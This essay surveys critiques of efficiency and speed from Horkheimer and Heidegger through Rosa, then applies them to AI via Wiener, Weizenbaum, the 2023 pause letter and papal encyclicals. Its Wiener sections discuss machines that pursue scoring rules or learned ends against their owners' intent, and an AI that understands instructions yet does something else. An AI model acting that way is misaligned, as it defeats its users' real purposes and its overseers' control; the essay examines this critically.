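The German philosopher Max Horkheimer was a founder of the Frankfurt School, a group of social theorists who moved to the United States after the Nazis came to power. He thought the problem was what people now mean by reason. His *End of Reason* starts from John Locke's list of the word's meanings, which include true principles, sound deductions and the "final cause," or purpose, of a thing. He argues that modern people have kept nearly everything on the list except purpose. Reason now means the "optimum adaptation of means to ends," which is as useful in war as in business.

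Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, contrasts the view that reason only helps people get what they want with an older view that reason could discover truths and norms that bind everyone. He argues that, on the newer view, reason can't show that freedom is better than oppression. The newer view also changes how people justify ordinary pleasures. Enjoyment is no longer reason enough to walk by a river, and the walk counts as reasonable only if it improves the walker's health or restores the capacity for work.

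Weber had also said that science can't rank ultimate values, but he regarded this as a limit on what anyone can prove. Horkheimer describes a loss, which is right only if the older kind of reason could do what its defenders said, and its record is mixed. Aristotle thought that reason showed some people to be slaves by nature. When people stopped believing that philosophers could discover such norms in the world, they lost a defense of slavery as well as a defense of freedom.

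In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology* (1941), Herbert Marcuse, another member of the Frankfurt School, illustrates this reduced kind of reason with a driver on a highway. The best route is already marked on the map, and signs show the driver where to turn, what to admire and when to stop for a drink. These directions are convenient, and anyone who ignored them would have a worse trip. The driver acts rationally by following them, and has no reason to ask who planned the road or who sells the drinks.

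At that time Marcuse still regarded technique as politically neutral and thought that democratic reform could put it to better use. His more pessimistic *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) argues that mechanization could free people from most of their work, but that governments and companies use it for defense and expansion, and their requirements shape leisure as well as work. He calls this society "irrational as a whole", even though each part of it runs sensibly, and says that it controls people with technology rather than terror. In his view, people have little wish to rebel because the system supplies them with goods such as cars and television sets.

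Marcuse needs a way to tell which of these wishes are people's own. He says that people must ultimately decide this for themselves, but only once they are free enough to give their own answer. Until then, on his account, a worker's silence is evidence of manipulation, and so is a worker's claim that the new car was worth the overtime. His theory has the same weakness as Ellul's, because no answer could count against it. A more modest test would be whether people still want the car after a year without advertisements or with shorter working hours.

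### Rivers, forests and perfect machines

Horkheimer and Marcuse wrote about how people reason, while Martin Heidegger's 1954 essay *The Question Concerning Technology* is about how things appear to people before they reason about methods. His main example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joins the banks and leaves the river as it was, but to the operators of a hydroelectric plant, the river is a source of water pressure. Heidegger admits that it is still a river in a landscape, but perhaps only as something the vacation industry offers to tour groups.

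Heidegger uses the word *Bestand*, or "standing-reserve," for things that people see as a stock of resources held for further use. A forest becomes a supply of wood fiber for paper mills, and even the forester becomes part of the supply. He calls this way of seeing *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing," and denies that any person or group decided to adopt it.

Heidegger's account adds to Ellul's, since people have to see a forest as a supply of timber before they can look for the most efficient way to cut it. But it is much too strong as a claim about how everything appears to modern people. An engineer, an angler and a widow scattering her husband's ashes can stand beside the same river and see quite different things. Heidegger thought art might keep other ways of seeing alive, but he wrote as if they were nearly gone.

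Such a broad view also makes it hard to distinguish ordinary technologies from monstrous ones. In a 1949 lecture, Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, said that mechanized agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Ellul, who had helped people escape from the Nazis, put shaving and the cremation of deportees on the same list. Both men were making a point about method, but the horror of the gas chambers lies mainly in their purpose, which a theory based only on method has to leave out.

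The German writer Friedrich Georg Jünger published a critique in 1946 whose English title is *The Failure of Technology: Perfection Without Purpose*. He argues that perfecting each technical process doesn't give the whole system a purpose. He also disputes that machines save labor. In his view, a machine seems to replace ten workers only if nobody counts the miners who fuel it and the mechanics and clerks who keep it running. He adds that technology consumes wealth instead of creating it, because the system uses up ores and fuels that it can't replace.

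The point about hidden labor is fair, and Mumford's example of the stone on rollers needed the same correction. But Jünger's claim was about totals, which moved in the opposite direction. Output per person in Western Europe more than doubled between 1950 and 1973, while people worked fewer hours a year. Ellul also thought Jünger was wrong to treat technical progress as opposed to economic progress. The worry about depleting resources and the complaint about purpose hold up better, the latter because a society can get rich without knowing how it wants to use its wealth.

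### Who or what is to blame?

These critics describe much the same society but disagree about what made it this way. Ellul says it is "useless to rail against capitalism," because the machine made the modern world. He points to workers who lose their jobs to a new machine. They have to adapt whoever owns the factory. In a capitalist country they wait for new industries to hire them, while the Soviet state retrained them or sent them to another part of the country.

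Marcuse blames the dominance of efficiency on the interests that control production. In *One-Dimensional Man* he says that organizing production to meet vital needs could leave individuals free to live as they liked, even under central control. Horkheimer traces the cause further back, to a long change in the meaning of reason. Jünger attributes it to a drive to exploit nature, and Heidegger thinks human decisions are not the cause.

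The disagreement matters because a new owner would improve the factory if Marcuse is right but would change little if Ellul is. Soviet history gives Ellul some support. In 1918 Lenin urged Soviet industry to adopt the methods of Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed workers' movements to find the one best way to do each job, so private ownership can't be the whole cause. But this doesn't refute Marcuse, who thought Soviet leaders also used industry to dominate people. A fairer test would need worker-controlled factories that compete in the same markets as ordinary ones.

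### Opening up design

In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg interprets Marcuse's basic claim as being that modern science and technology are essentially implicated in domination. This claim leaves unclear whether the fault lies in technology itself or in the particular machines that powerful people have chosen to build. Feenberg defends the second view. He argues that engineers can usually find several designs that work, and that efficiency can't determine which is best because each serves a different mix of interests. Some group has to decide, and a democracy can let more groups take part, including the workers and users who live with the result.

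One of Feenberg's examples is the steamboat boiler. In the first half of the nineteenth century, exploding boilers killed or injured thousands of people on American rivers. Owners objected to the cost of safer designs, and passengers kept buying tickets. In 1852 Congress passed an effective safety law, and accidents fell. Thicker walls and safety valves then became part of what engineers meant by a proper boiler. Engineers still looked for the most efficient boiler, but they now chose among safer designs.

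This is a good answer to the idea that efficiency determines the design, but a weaker one to the lost-control claim, because the law worked by binding every American owner at once, so none lost business by being careful. Where no authority can do that, the people affected may agree on a better design and still not get it. A democratic choice may also disappoint the critics, since voters who fully understand the alternatives may still prefer the faster boat.

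### Drift and reverse adaptation

The American political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), keeps part of Ellul's argument without claiming that technology has a life of its own. In Winner's account, people make all the decisions, but their earlier decisions constrain later ones. Once a country depends on cars, it needs roads, fuel stations, traffic police and trained mechanics, and a government that neglects these will anger its citizens. Technologies also have unintended consequences, so a society can drift a long way through a series of small, reasonable choices. Winner makes this drift, which Mumford had noticed earlier, central to his argument.

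Winner's most useful idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. A large organization may look for a new mission that fits its equipment, or promote the need that its product serves. The police files would be an example if officers began to look for new offenses because the index made them easy to find. Researchers can check this claim, unlike Ellul's claim that ends have disappeared. They can compare the reasons people gave for funding a system with the reasons they give for keeping it, and count the organizations that closed once they had done their job.

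A change of mission isn't always bad. The American charity now called the March of Dimes began as a campaign against polio. After a vaccine made that work much less urgent, the charity turned to birth defects in 1958 instead of dissolving. It had fundraisers and volunteers in need of a purpose, which fits Winner's description, but birth defects were a serious problem and the money did some good. To call reverse adaptation a loss, a critic has to show that the new end is worse than what people would otherwise have done with the same resources.

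Winner also argues that the problem does not depend on the speed of change. If there were never another invention, he writes, people would still have to work out what technology means in their lives. A town built around the car would depend on it just as much if car design did not change for fifty years.

### A duty to the distant future

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had studied with Heidegger, examined what people owe to those who will live with the effects of technological choices. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argues that older moral theories dealt mainly with nearby and short-lived effects. Modern technology can alter the conditions of life for people born centuries from now, and some of the changes are permanent. Jonas concludes that people must act so that genuine human life can continue, and that they have a duty to investigate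 the possible distant effects of their actions.

Ellul thought that nobody could foresee all the consequences of a technique, and that by the time people saw them it was too late to choose. Jonas accepts that people have more power than they can foresee the effects of, but treats this as a reason for caution. He says that when the stakes are very high and the forecasts disagree, people should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. In his view, they may gamble with what belongs to them, but not with the existence of humanity.

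Jonas's rule works best when one option could end in catastrophe and the other is merely disappointing. It gives less guidance when both could end in catastrophe. A country that abandons a new energy source because of what might go wrong may burn more coal, and one that delays a vaccine may have a worse epidemic. People then have to compare how likely the disasters are, which requires the kind of prediction Jonas thought was so hard to make. The rule also sets a limit rather than a direction, since many possible futures would preserve genuine human life and people would still have to choose among them.

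## Theories of why modern societies keep speeding up

Winner did not blame the speed of change, but the French theorist Paul Virilio, the American political scientist William Scheuerman and the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa think speed itself does harm. Virilio wrote mostly about war, Scheuerman writes about lawmaking, and Rosa tries to explain why almost everything in modern life keeps getting faster.

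### Speed as power

Virilio argued in *Speed and Politics* (1977) that power belongs to whoever can move fastest. A fast army chooses where to fight, so its enemy has to match its speed or lose. Once both sides are equally fast, neither has an advantage and both have less time to think. Virilio's example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By his figures, each superpower then had fifteen minutes' warning of a nuclear attack, and Soviet missiles in Cuba would have cut the American warning to thirty seconds. No president can consult a cabinet in that time, and Virilio expected governments to leave such decisions to automatic systems.

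This explains how societies could lose control of the pace, but rivals have sometimes given themselves more time to decide. The United States and the Soviet Union put missiles on submarines that could survive a first strike, which made it less urgent to fire at the first warning of an attack. In 1987 they agreed to scrap a class of land-based missiles that could arrive within minutes, and the treaty lasted until 2019.

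Virilio also held that every technology brings its own accident. "When you invent the ship, you also invent the shipwreck," he says in a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Technology, Speed, and Power*. He thought engineers could improve a machine only by admitting what might go wrong with it. That is sensible, but it isn't an argument against speed, since airliners are much faster than cars and kill far fewer people per mile. His case is stronger when speed removes the warning that early accidents usually give. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update and withdrew it after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it crashed about 8.5 million computers. If the company had released it over a week, it would probably have stopped after the first few thousand crashes.

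### Presidents and parliaments

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), Scheuerman argues that the separation of powers rests on assumptions about time. Legislators debate slowly and write general rules for the future, judges rule on what people have already done, and the executive deals with the present. This works as long as the future resembles the present enough for statutes to stay useful. When markets and technologies change quickly, statutes go out of date sooner. Legislators then write vague statutes and leave the details to government departments, or they grant emergency powers, and either response gives the executive more power even if no one decided that it should have it.

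The American financial crisis of 2008 only partly fits this account. On September 20 the Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft that would let it spend $700 billion on bad mortgage assets and bar courts from reviewing its decisions. The House rejected a revised bill on September 29, share prices plunged, and four days later Congress passed a much longer one that included oversight and judicial review. The panic did push power toward the Treasury, but legislators changed the terms within two weeks. Scheuerman's argument also depends on executives being quick, but a government agency can take years to write a regulation.

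Still, this is the deliberation claim in a form that applies to institutions rather than individuals.

### Three kinds of acceleration

Rosa published his theory in German in 2005, and it appeared in English as *Social Acceleration* in 2013. He defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time (Gros and López-González, *Social Practices Under the Acceleration Regime*, 2026). The quantity may be goods, messages, tasks or changes in how people live.

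Rosa distinguishes three kinds of acceleration. Technological acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. The acceleration of social change means jobs, customs and knowledge go out of date faster. Driving for Uber, for example, is a job that didn't exist a generation ago. The acceleration of the pace of life means people do and experience more in a day, and feel short of time.

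Faster technology would slow the pace of life if people did the same number of tasks, but they get busier when the number of tasks grows faster than the time per task shrinks. Suppose an office worker writes ten letters a day at twelve minutes each, which takes two hours. If email halves the time per message and the worker now writes thirty a day, the messages take three hours.

Rosa explains why societies keep speeding up by describing a loop. New technology changes what people expect of one another, so once most offices have email, customers want an answer the same day and leave firms that reply by post. People then fit more into each day to keep up, and because they are short of time, they want quicker tools. In a summary quoted by The Frailest Thing, the journalist Tom Vanderbilt writes that this "begets a call for faster technologies."

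Rosa also describes three motors that drive the loop from outside. He considers economic competition the most important, since a firm that produces faster can undercut its rivals. The second is the division of society into specialized fields such as science, law and finance, because changes in one field force the others to adjust. The third is cultural. People who no longer expect eternal life try to get more out of this one, and living faster can seem like a way to fit in more than one lifetime's experiences.

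Some parts of this account have much better evidence than others. Vanderbilt reports Rosa's estimates that people travel about 100 times faster than in pre-modern times and that communication sped up 10 million-fold in the twentieth century. Those figures establish technological acceleration, but time-use records are needed to show whether people's days have become fuller.

### Growing to stay the same

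Rosa calls the larger pattern dynamic stabilization. In *Resonance as a Source of Resilience for Adolescents and Adults*, he describes a society as modern when it needs growth, acceleration and innovation just "to maintain the institutional status quo."

Jobs are the simplest example. If output per hour rises 2 percent a year, people can make the same goods in about 2 percent fewer hours. Output then has to grow 2 percent a year, doubling every 35 years, to keep everyone employed for the same hours. Pensions and public debts add to the pressure to expand output when governments have counted on growth to pay for them. A country whose output stops growing loses jobs and tax revenue.

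A society can gradually stop discussing its purpose without anyone deciding to. People who disagree about nearly everything else can agree on growth, because hospitals, armies and opera houses all need money. Rosa, in *Preface*, an essay on the good life, adds that twentieth-century states deliberately left individuals to decide what makes life worth living, and provided resources that would be useful whatever they decided. But individuals have to compete for many of those resources, and competition comes with deadlines. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann observed in 1968 that tasks with deadlines tend to push aside tasks without them. A manager will notice a late report by tomorrow, so a firm can reasonably put off discussing its purpose each time a report is due, and never have the discussion.

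Simmel thought people lose sight of their ends because they become absorbed in the means. In Rosa's account, people may remember their ends and still keep putting them off. If Rosa is right, people should go back to what they say they value when the pressure lifts. If they fill the free time with more of the same work, Simmel's explanation seems more likely.

Rosa overstates how much growth a society needs. If productivity rose 2 percent a year and working hours fell at the same rate, output could stay flat and everyone could keep a job. Western Europeans did take part of their productivity gains as shorter hours after 1950. Japan's economy grew only about 1 percent a year between the early 1990s and 2019, yet unemployment never rose much above 5 percent and its institutions survived. Rosa could reply that Japanese governments ran up debts worth more than twice annual output while trying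 to restart growth. Japan is evidence that a society can live with slow growth, but hardly evidence that it no longer depends on growth.

### On the way to the airport

In *Tuning Back to the World* (2026), an interview with Mario Cosenza and Alessia Gifuni, Rosa says that slowness should not be the goal, "nor is speed as such the problem," though readers often take him for an advocate of slowness. He objects to speed when it produces alienation, by which he means a distorted relation to other people, things and oneself. He describes modern people as "always on our way to the airport," and someone rushing to catch a plane has to ignore everyone on the way, even a person they might have fallen in love with.

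Rosa calls the opposite resonance, a relation in which the world seems to respond. He told Cosenza and Gifuni that it has four elements. Something affects a person, the person responds and feels that the response has an effect, the encounter changes them, and there is a moment of what he calls transgression. Nobody can produce resonance at will or know beforehand how it will change them. Some people find it in Beethoven and others in Metallica, and Rosa says he has twice gone to a Pink Floyd concert excited and not found it. Governments can't supply resonance, but they can reduce the time pressure, competition and fear that make it unlikely.

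The law professor Frank Pasquale, reviewing Rosa in Church Life Journal's *Time and Meaning*, uses the idea to distinguish good kinds of speed from bad. He would happily teleport to another city but wouldn't want an exoskeleton to take him through a museum in 15 minutes instead of 45. This is a reason to speed up some activities and not others, a choice about direction rather than overall speed.

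Resonance is hard to use as a standard because it is difficult to observe. Critics have also called the theory paternalist, a charge that *Hartmut Rosa's Critical Theory of Resonance versus Acceleration* tries to answer. Gros and López-González suggest a more modest test, based on the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's idea that practices have aims built into them. People go to a doctor for their health, so a doctor who is too rushed to examine them properly fails by medicine's own standard, and one can see this without a theory of the good life. The test is less useful when people disagree about a practice's aim, as they might about the aim of marking essays.

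### Whose time?

The sociologist Judy Wajcman objects to this kind of theory in *Pressed for Time* (2015). She argues that speed is unevenly distributed. A traveler can hurry to the airport because a taxi driver has been waiting for a fare, and the driver may have too much empty time. In the 1970s, Ivan Illich had said that when some people travel at high speed by car, others lose time. A critic in *New Left Review* similarly complains that Rosa treats the affluent and the poor as equally at risk of exhaustion, and so draws attention away from inequality.

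Wajcman also argues that the same device can save time for one person and take it from another. A phone lets a parent leave the office early and take calls from home, but it also lets a hospital call in a nurse on a day off. The difference is who decides when the phone matters. She therefore thinks that social priorities set the pace rather than gadgets. For example, fiber-optic technology didn't require anyone to build the cable between Chicago and New Jersey that the company Spread Networks finished in 2010. The cable cost a reported $300 million and made financial trades about three milliseconds faster.

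Rosa can easily accept the point about devices, because in his theory a faster tool only makes it possible to save time, and people's expectations determine whether they do. He can partly answer the point about inequality, since his theory implies that people who can't keep up will be left with time they don't want, and he counts the unemployed among the victims. But if hurried bankers and idle jobseekers both count as evidence for his theory, he needs to say what would count against it. The two groups also need different remedies, since a banker might be better off with less work and a jobseeker with more.

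Wajcman and Rosa disagree mainly over priorities. Wajcman is right that people chose to build the cable. Rosa can reply that a trading firm that refused to use it would lose trades to firms that used it, and that such competition explains why societies with very different priorities have all sped up. But he can't show that common rules would fail. The stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second so that the fastest traders gain less from their speed. The delay works, but IEX handles only a few percent of American share trading, and most orders still go to exchanges without a delay. People can build a slower market, but getting everyone to use it would probably take a regulator.

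### From acting to executing

In *Situation und Konstellation*, Rosa (2026) turns from how fast people act to whether they still act at all. In one of his examples, Nils Petersen, a much-loved striker for the German football club Freiburg, came on as a substitute in his last home match in 2023 and scored twice, but the referee had to cancel the second goal after a video assistant found a slight foul earlier in the move. In another, Danish welfare clerks turned away homeless people who were entitled to help, because the software required identification numbers they didn't have.

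Rosa says that the referee and the clerks were carrying out decisions instead of using their own judgment. He calls this kind of arrangement a constellation, in which someone outside has usually fixed both the ends and the means. This can also obscure the ends. A clerk may know exactly what the benefit is for, but the form has no space to record that purpose. Rosa grants that strict rules prevent favoritism and corruption. His football example shows why they are needed, since a referee who spares popular players is unfair to everyone else.

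In Rosa's account, AI takes over once people have reduced a job to executing rules. A teacher who only checks essays against a list of criteria is doing something that AI can do better and faster. Rosa goes further in *Lo spazio di manovra si è eroso*, an interview with Gergolet (2026), and says that AI replaces action rather than making it easier. If he asks it for an obituary, it writes one for him. He also says that people develop moral judgment by exercising it, so a teacher who gives a bad grade should be able to take responsibility for it as a moral judgment. If teachers can't do that, he says, it would be better to leave grading to machines.

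The distinction between judging and executing separates people from AI less neatly than Rosa suggests. The Danish software had fixed fields, but a language model doesn't need them. It can find the original idea in a badly organized essay, and a welfare office could allow it to waive a missing number. Rosa's point about responsibility is stronger because it doesn't depend on how well the AI judges. Someone who has an AI write a friend's obituary may get a better text without having done what they wanted to do for the friend. But someone who writes the obituary and then asks an AI to correct the grammar has still written it.

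## How the arguments were applied to advanced AI

Rosa came to AI after two decades of writing about speed. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener reached some of the same questions through engineering. During the Second World War he worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns at where a plane was about to be, and in 1948 he gave the name cybernetics to the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He spent much of his later career warning that people were handing decisions to machines before working out what they wanted.

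### Know-how and know-what

After the war, American newspapers liked to praise the country's "know-how." In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, revised in 1954, Wiener complained that the United States had much less "know-what," the ability to decide what its purposes should be. He described a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano and, within a week or two, clearly cared little for the music and a great deal about the mechanism. Wiener thought this attitude was fine in a high-school student but worrying in people who would shape the country's future.

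The story illustrates the displacement claim and is easier to check than most of Simmel's examples, because anyone can see whether the owner of a piano listens to it. The engineer may still have lost nothing, since he bought the piano for himself and some people enjoy mechanisms for their own sake. The problem arises when people with his tastes choose what to build for everyone else.

Wiener describes two ways a decision-making machine can go wrong. A machine that can't learn carries out its orders literally, like the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw," in which a father wishes for money and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. A machine that learns is more like a genie from a bottle, because it may make decisions that its owners would never have made or accepted. For example, a chess machine that learns will keep playing chess if its designers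 fix the rules permanently. If they let the rules change through learning too, Wiener says, it may turn without notice into a machine that does something else.

In the older examples, from Simmel's chain of steps to Ellul's police index, people chose the means, even if they chose badly. Wiener wrote about machines that can choose further means, and his chess machine example shows how the task itself might gradually change.

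### The bottle factory

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagines a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsalable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener's argument starts from the checkers programs of the 1950s, which, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who wrote them. The programmers had written every rule but still couldn't foresee how the programs would play. Wiener accepts that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, but perhaps not until long after it has finished its task. An off switch doesn't solve this, because people also need to know when to use it. He compares them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because they get no signals about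 where their legs are. If people can't step in once a fast process has begun, they have to make sure beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation."

AI researchers now call a version of this the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the ends that people intend. Wiener also gave a military example. Designers can't train a machine on real nuclear wars, so they would have to use war games. If the scoring rules leave out something the country cares about, the machine may choose a strategy that scores well in the game but would destroy the country in a real war.

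The factory owner knows that he wants a profit, and he would stop the machines if he saw the inventory. His case resembles that of the country that measures its progress by the coal it burns, but automation makes the problem worse. A quarry owner in that country still knows what the stone is for and may feel foolish, whereas a simple program will keep making bottles. This part of Wiener's warning is dated, because a current language model in charge of the factory would probably check the sales figures, having learned from text that companies make bottles to sell them. Wiener's genie is the greater worry today, because a system can understand an instruction well and still do something else.

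Simmel thought people lose sight of their ends because they can't attend to the whole chain of steps at once, so they concentrate on the current one. An AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, could relieve them of that. Someone who no longer has to think about the steps might think about the end again. But they might also never learn, or learn too late, that one of the agent's steps sacrificed something they cared about. A traveler going home for a funeral who asks an agent for the cheapest trip may find out only at the airport that the flight it booked lands after the service.

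### Masters and slaves

Wiener's argument that machines might come to have ends of their own is weaker. He says that slave owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that no slave could be completely both, and that a clever Greek philosopher must often have controlled the Roman who owned him. But an enslaved philosopher had purposes of his own before anyone bought him, while whether an AI system has any, and which ones, depends on how its developers trained it. The analogy still supports the more modest conclusion that people who rely on an adviser that understands their affairs better than they do may end up doing what it recommends, whether or not it has purposes of its own.

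Wiener was more afraid of people than of machines. In 1948 Père Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, reviewed his work in *Le Monde* and imagined a machine that could govern a state by predicting how citizens would behave. Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take over. He feared that a small group would use it to control everyone else, or that political leaders would adopt equally narrow methods without the machine. He added that when an organization uses people only as "cogs and levers and rods," it hardly matters that they are made of flesh and blood. Rosa's Danish welfare clerks are a recent example of people being used this way.

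The 1960 article ends with a discussion of the pace of science. Wiener argued that a scientist's working life covers so little of the history of science that no individual can easily see where the work is leading. He thought it naive to assume that "the faster we rush ahead" to use new powers, the better. This is an early form of the deliberation claim, although he gives no case in which more time led to a better decision. He also did not expect engineers to settle questions of purpose by themselves. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he linked "the evaluation of human purposes" to ethics and religion.

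### What computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed doubts because of how people responded to his own program. ELIZA, which he published in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. It had almost no information about the world, yet users confided in it, and some psychiatrists suggested that a computer could one day treat several hundred patients an hour. That would be an enormous increase in the number of patients treated, but Weizenbaum was appalled because he thought that therapy depends on one person understanding another.

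In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum separates what computers can do from what people ought to use them for. He opposes using them in roles that call for respect, understanding and love between people. He also opposes projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, unless the projects meet a pressing need that people can't meet another way. His example is automatic speech recognition, then an expensive research program with military funding. He doubts that it meets any such need and expects governments to use it to listen to telephone calls.

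Governments can use speech recognition to search recorded calls. Deaf people also use it to read live captions, which many of them would call a pressing need. Weizenbaum's rule requires the kind of foresight that he said people lack. He foresaw the surveillance better than the captions, so his rule would have stopped a technology that did a lot of good.

Weizenbaum's argument about judges is stronger. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that people couldn't tell a computer. Weizenbaum replied that even if a computer could reach the same verdicts, people shouldn't ask it to, because a defendant should answer to someone who shares the human condition. Advances in AI don't affect that reply, but they do affect his other argument, that computers lack the wisdom for such tasks, because it depends on what computers can do. Whether they affect his therapy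 example depends on what patients want. If patients mainly want relief from depression, a clinical trial can show whether a program provides it. If they want another person to understand them, no trial result will make the program a substitute, though someone with no therapist available may still prefer it to nothing.

Weizenbaum drew on Horkheimer and called his last chapter "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason." He also made an argument about direction that Horkheimer could not have made. He said that banks, armies and welfare offices were outgrowing their old methods after the war, and that computers arrived just in time to keep them going. Without computers, a government might have had to simplify its welfare system or hand it to local communities. Faster methods can therefore let people avoid reconsidering an arrangement that was about to fail. But he can't show that the alternative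 would have been better, and a welfare office that can't process its claims may pay people late instead of reforming.

### The questions in the pause letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They made the lost-control claim when they described the laboratories as locked in an "out-of-control race."

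The signatories ask whether to let machines flood information channels with propaganda, whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones," whether to develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. They add that people must not leave such decisions to "unelected tech leaders."

Hardly anyone would answer yes to the questions about propaganda and losing control, which are mostly about danger. The question about jobs is different, because people who understand AI equally well and agree that it is safe could still disagree about the answer. The word "fulfilling" implies that some work is worth having for its own sake, so an economy that produced the same goods without it would have lost something. The question about nonhuman minds raises both kinds of worry, since someone might object to being replaced even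 by benevolent successors.

The letter's proposed six-month pause addresses the dangers it describes better than the questions it raises about AI's purpose. During the pause, experts were to develop shared safety protocols, and developers were to make existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable. None of that would settle which jobs a country wants to keep. Six months is also a short time to debate such questions, and the signatories proposed no assembly, referendum or inquiry for doing so.

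### Guardini, Francis and the technocratic paradigm

The Catholic Church had been developing its own critique for decades, much of it based on the German theologian Romano Guardini. Guardini argued that modern people regard every increase in power as progress, even though "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well." Eureka Street, an Australian Jesuit magazine, traces the passage to his book *The End of the Modern World*. He did not want people to give up power. In an extract from his 1951 book on power, *Die Macht*, which Roberts reproduces, he says that exercising power is essential to being human and that its seriousness is "grounded in responsibility." Guardini was concerned that people's ability to judge falls behind their ability to act, whereas Gandhi objected to railways because speed favors people who do harm.

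Francis (2015) included Guardini's point in *Laudato si'*, an encyclical (a letter in which a pope sets out Church teaching) mainly about the environment. He also repeated Paul VI's warning that scientific advances and economic growth will turn against humanity "unless they are accompanied by authentic social and moral progress." He called the underlying error the technocratic paradigm, which means letting efficiency, control and profit alone shape decisions. In a later letter, *Laudate Deum* (2023), part of which appears in The BYTE's *A Growing Technocratic Paradigm*, he reported a "new advance" of this paradigm, gave AI as an example, and wrote that the paradigm "monstrously feeds upon itself."

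The paradigm resembles Ellul's rule of efficiency, with two differences. Francis includes profit, so he doesn't treat ownership as irrelevant the way Ellul did. He also says people are free to limit technology and direct it toward another kind of progress. That makes his position easier to defend than Ellul's, but he needs to explain why people so seldom use this freedom.

### Magnifica Humanitas

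Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI, on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII had addressed the condition of industrial workers. In paragraph 92, Leo XIV (2026) adopts the idea of the technocratic paradigm, citing *Laudato si'*. He repeats Guardini's line about power in paragraph 93 and Paul VI's warning in paragraph 94, where he argues that humanity's means can grow without people becoming more human.

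Like Adams's claim, this one compares two rates of growth. Technological power is easy to measure, as Adams did with coal, but moral growth has no comparable measure. History gives some reason for hope, because moral progress has sometimes kept up with technology or at least prevented the worst. As their power grew over the past two centuries, people abolished legal slavery almost everywhere, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But these changes took generations, while AI capabilities have grown a great deal in a few years, so the gap Leo describes could open even if people are slowly getting wiser.

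In paragraph 106, Leo XIV presents slower adoption of AI as a form of care. For example, a hospital might introduce a diagnostic system one ward at a time so that doctors can learn where it makes mistakes. Slowness serves a purpose there and isn't a value in itself, which is also Rosa's view. But if the system finds tumors that doctors miss, the delay harms patients in the last ward to get it. Waiting is a form of care only when people use the time to learn or decide something, and when what they learn outweighs what the patients lose.

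In paragraph 107, Leo makes his most important addition to the older critique, arguing that aligning AI with moral values is not enough if only a few people decide which values. Wiener had told people to put in the purpose "which we really desire," and Leo's objection concerns the word "we." If a company solved the alignment problem completely, its system would follow the company's moral rules without error. But if a billion people then asked it about divorce, military service or the care of a dying parent, a small staff would influence all of those decisions, and the people affected would have no say in the rules.

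However, somebody has to choose a product's default behavior, and a system without any moral rules would help people do terrible things. Users can also switch to a competitor with different rules, as long as there are several. An unsympathetic reader might add that a small number of people also define moral teaching for more than a billion in the Catholic Church. Leo could answer that Catholics know when a pope is teaching them and can argue with him, whereas people who ask a chatbot for practical advice may not notice the moral view behind the answer. If so, publishing the rules and letting outsiders help write them would answer part of his objection.

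Leo XIV then calls in paragraph 110 for "disarming" AI, by which he means freeing it from competition. The word is apt because disarmament is something rivals do together. A hospital or company that slows down alone may lose patients or customers to one that doesn't, so the care he recommends in paragraph 106 will often depend on the kind of agreement he calls for in paragraph 110. The pacing proposals that AI companies made in 2026 also depend on agreement among rivals.

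His argument relies on the weaker form of the lost-control claim, that competition makes choosing hard. A moral appeal would be the obvious remedy if people had stopped caring about ends, but it does less for people who already want a different course and are afraid to move first. They need a way to check that the others have slowed down too. Under the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had inspectors to confirm that each side was destroying its missiles, but copies of a computer program are much harder to count. A pope can help make such an agreement respectable, but governments would have to write and enforce it.

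### Is a data center efficient?

In a draft conference talk, *Ellul and the post-efficiency landscape of AI*, Alexander (2024) asks whether Ellul's critique of efficiency still applies to a technology that uses so many resources. Twentieth-century engineers tried to get the most from a given quantity of fuel or labor, but generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, seems to save only time. Alexander cites press forecasts from 2024 that AI data centers would add 323 terawatt-hours to American electricity demand by 2030, and that AI could use up to 6.6 billion cubic meters of water by 2027, nearly two-thirds of what England uses in a year.

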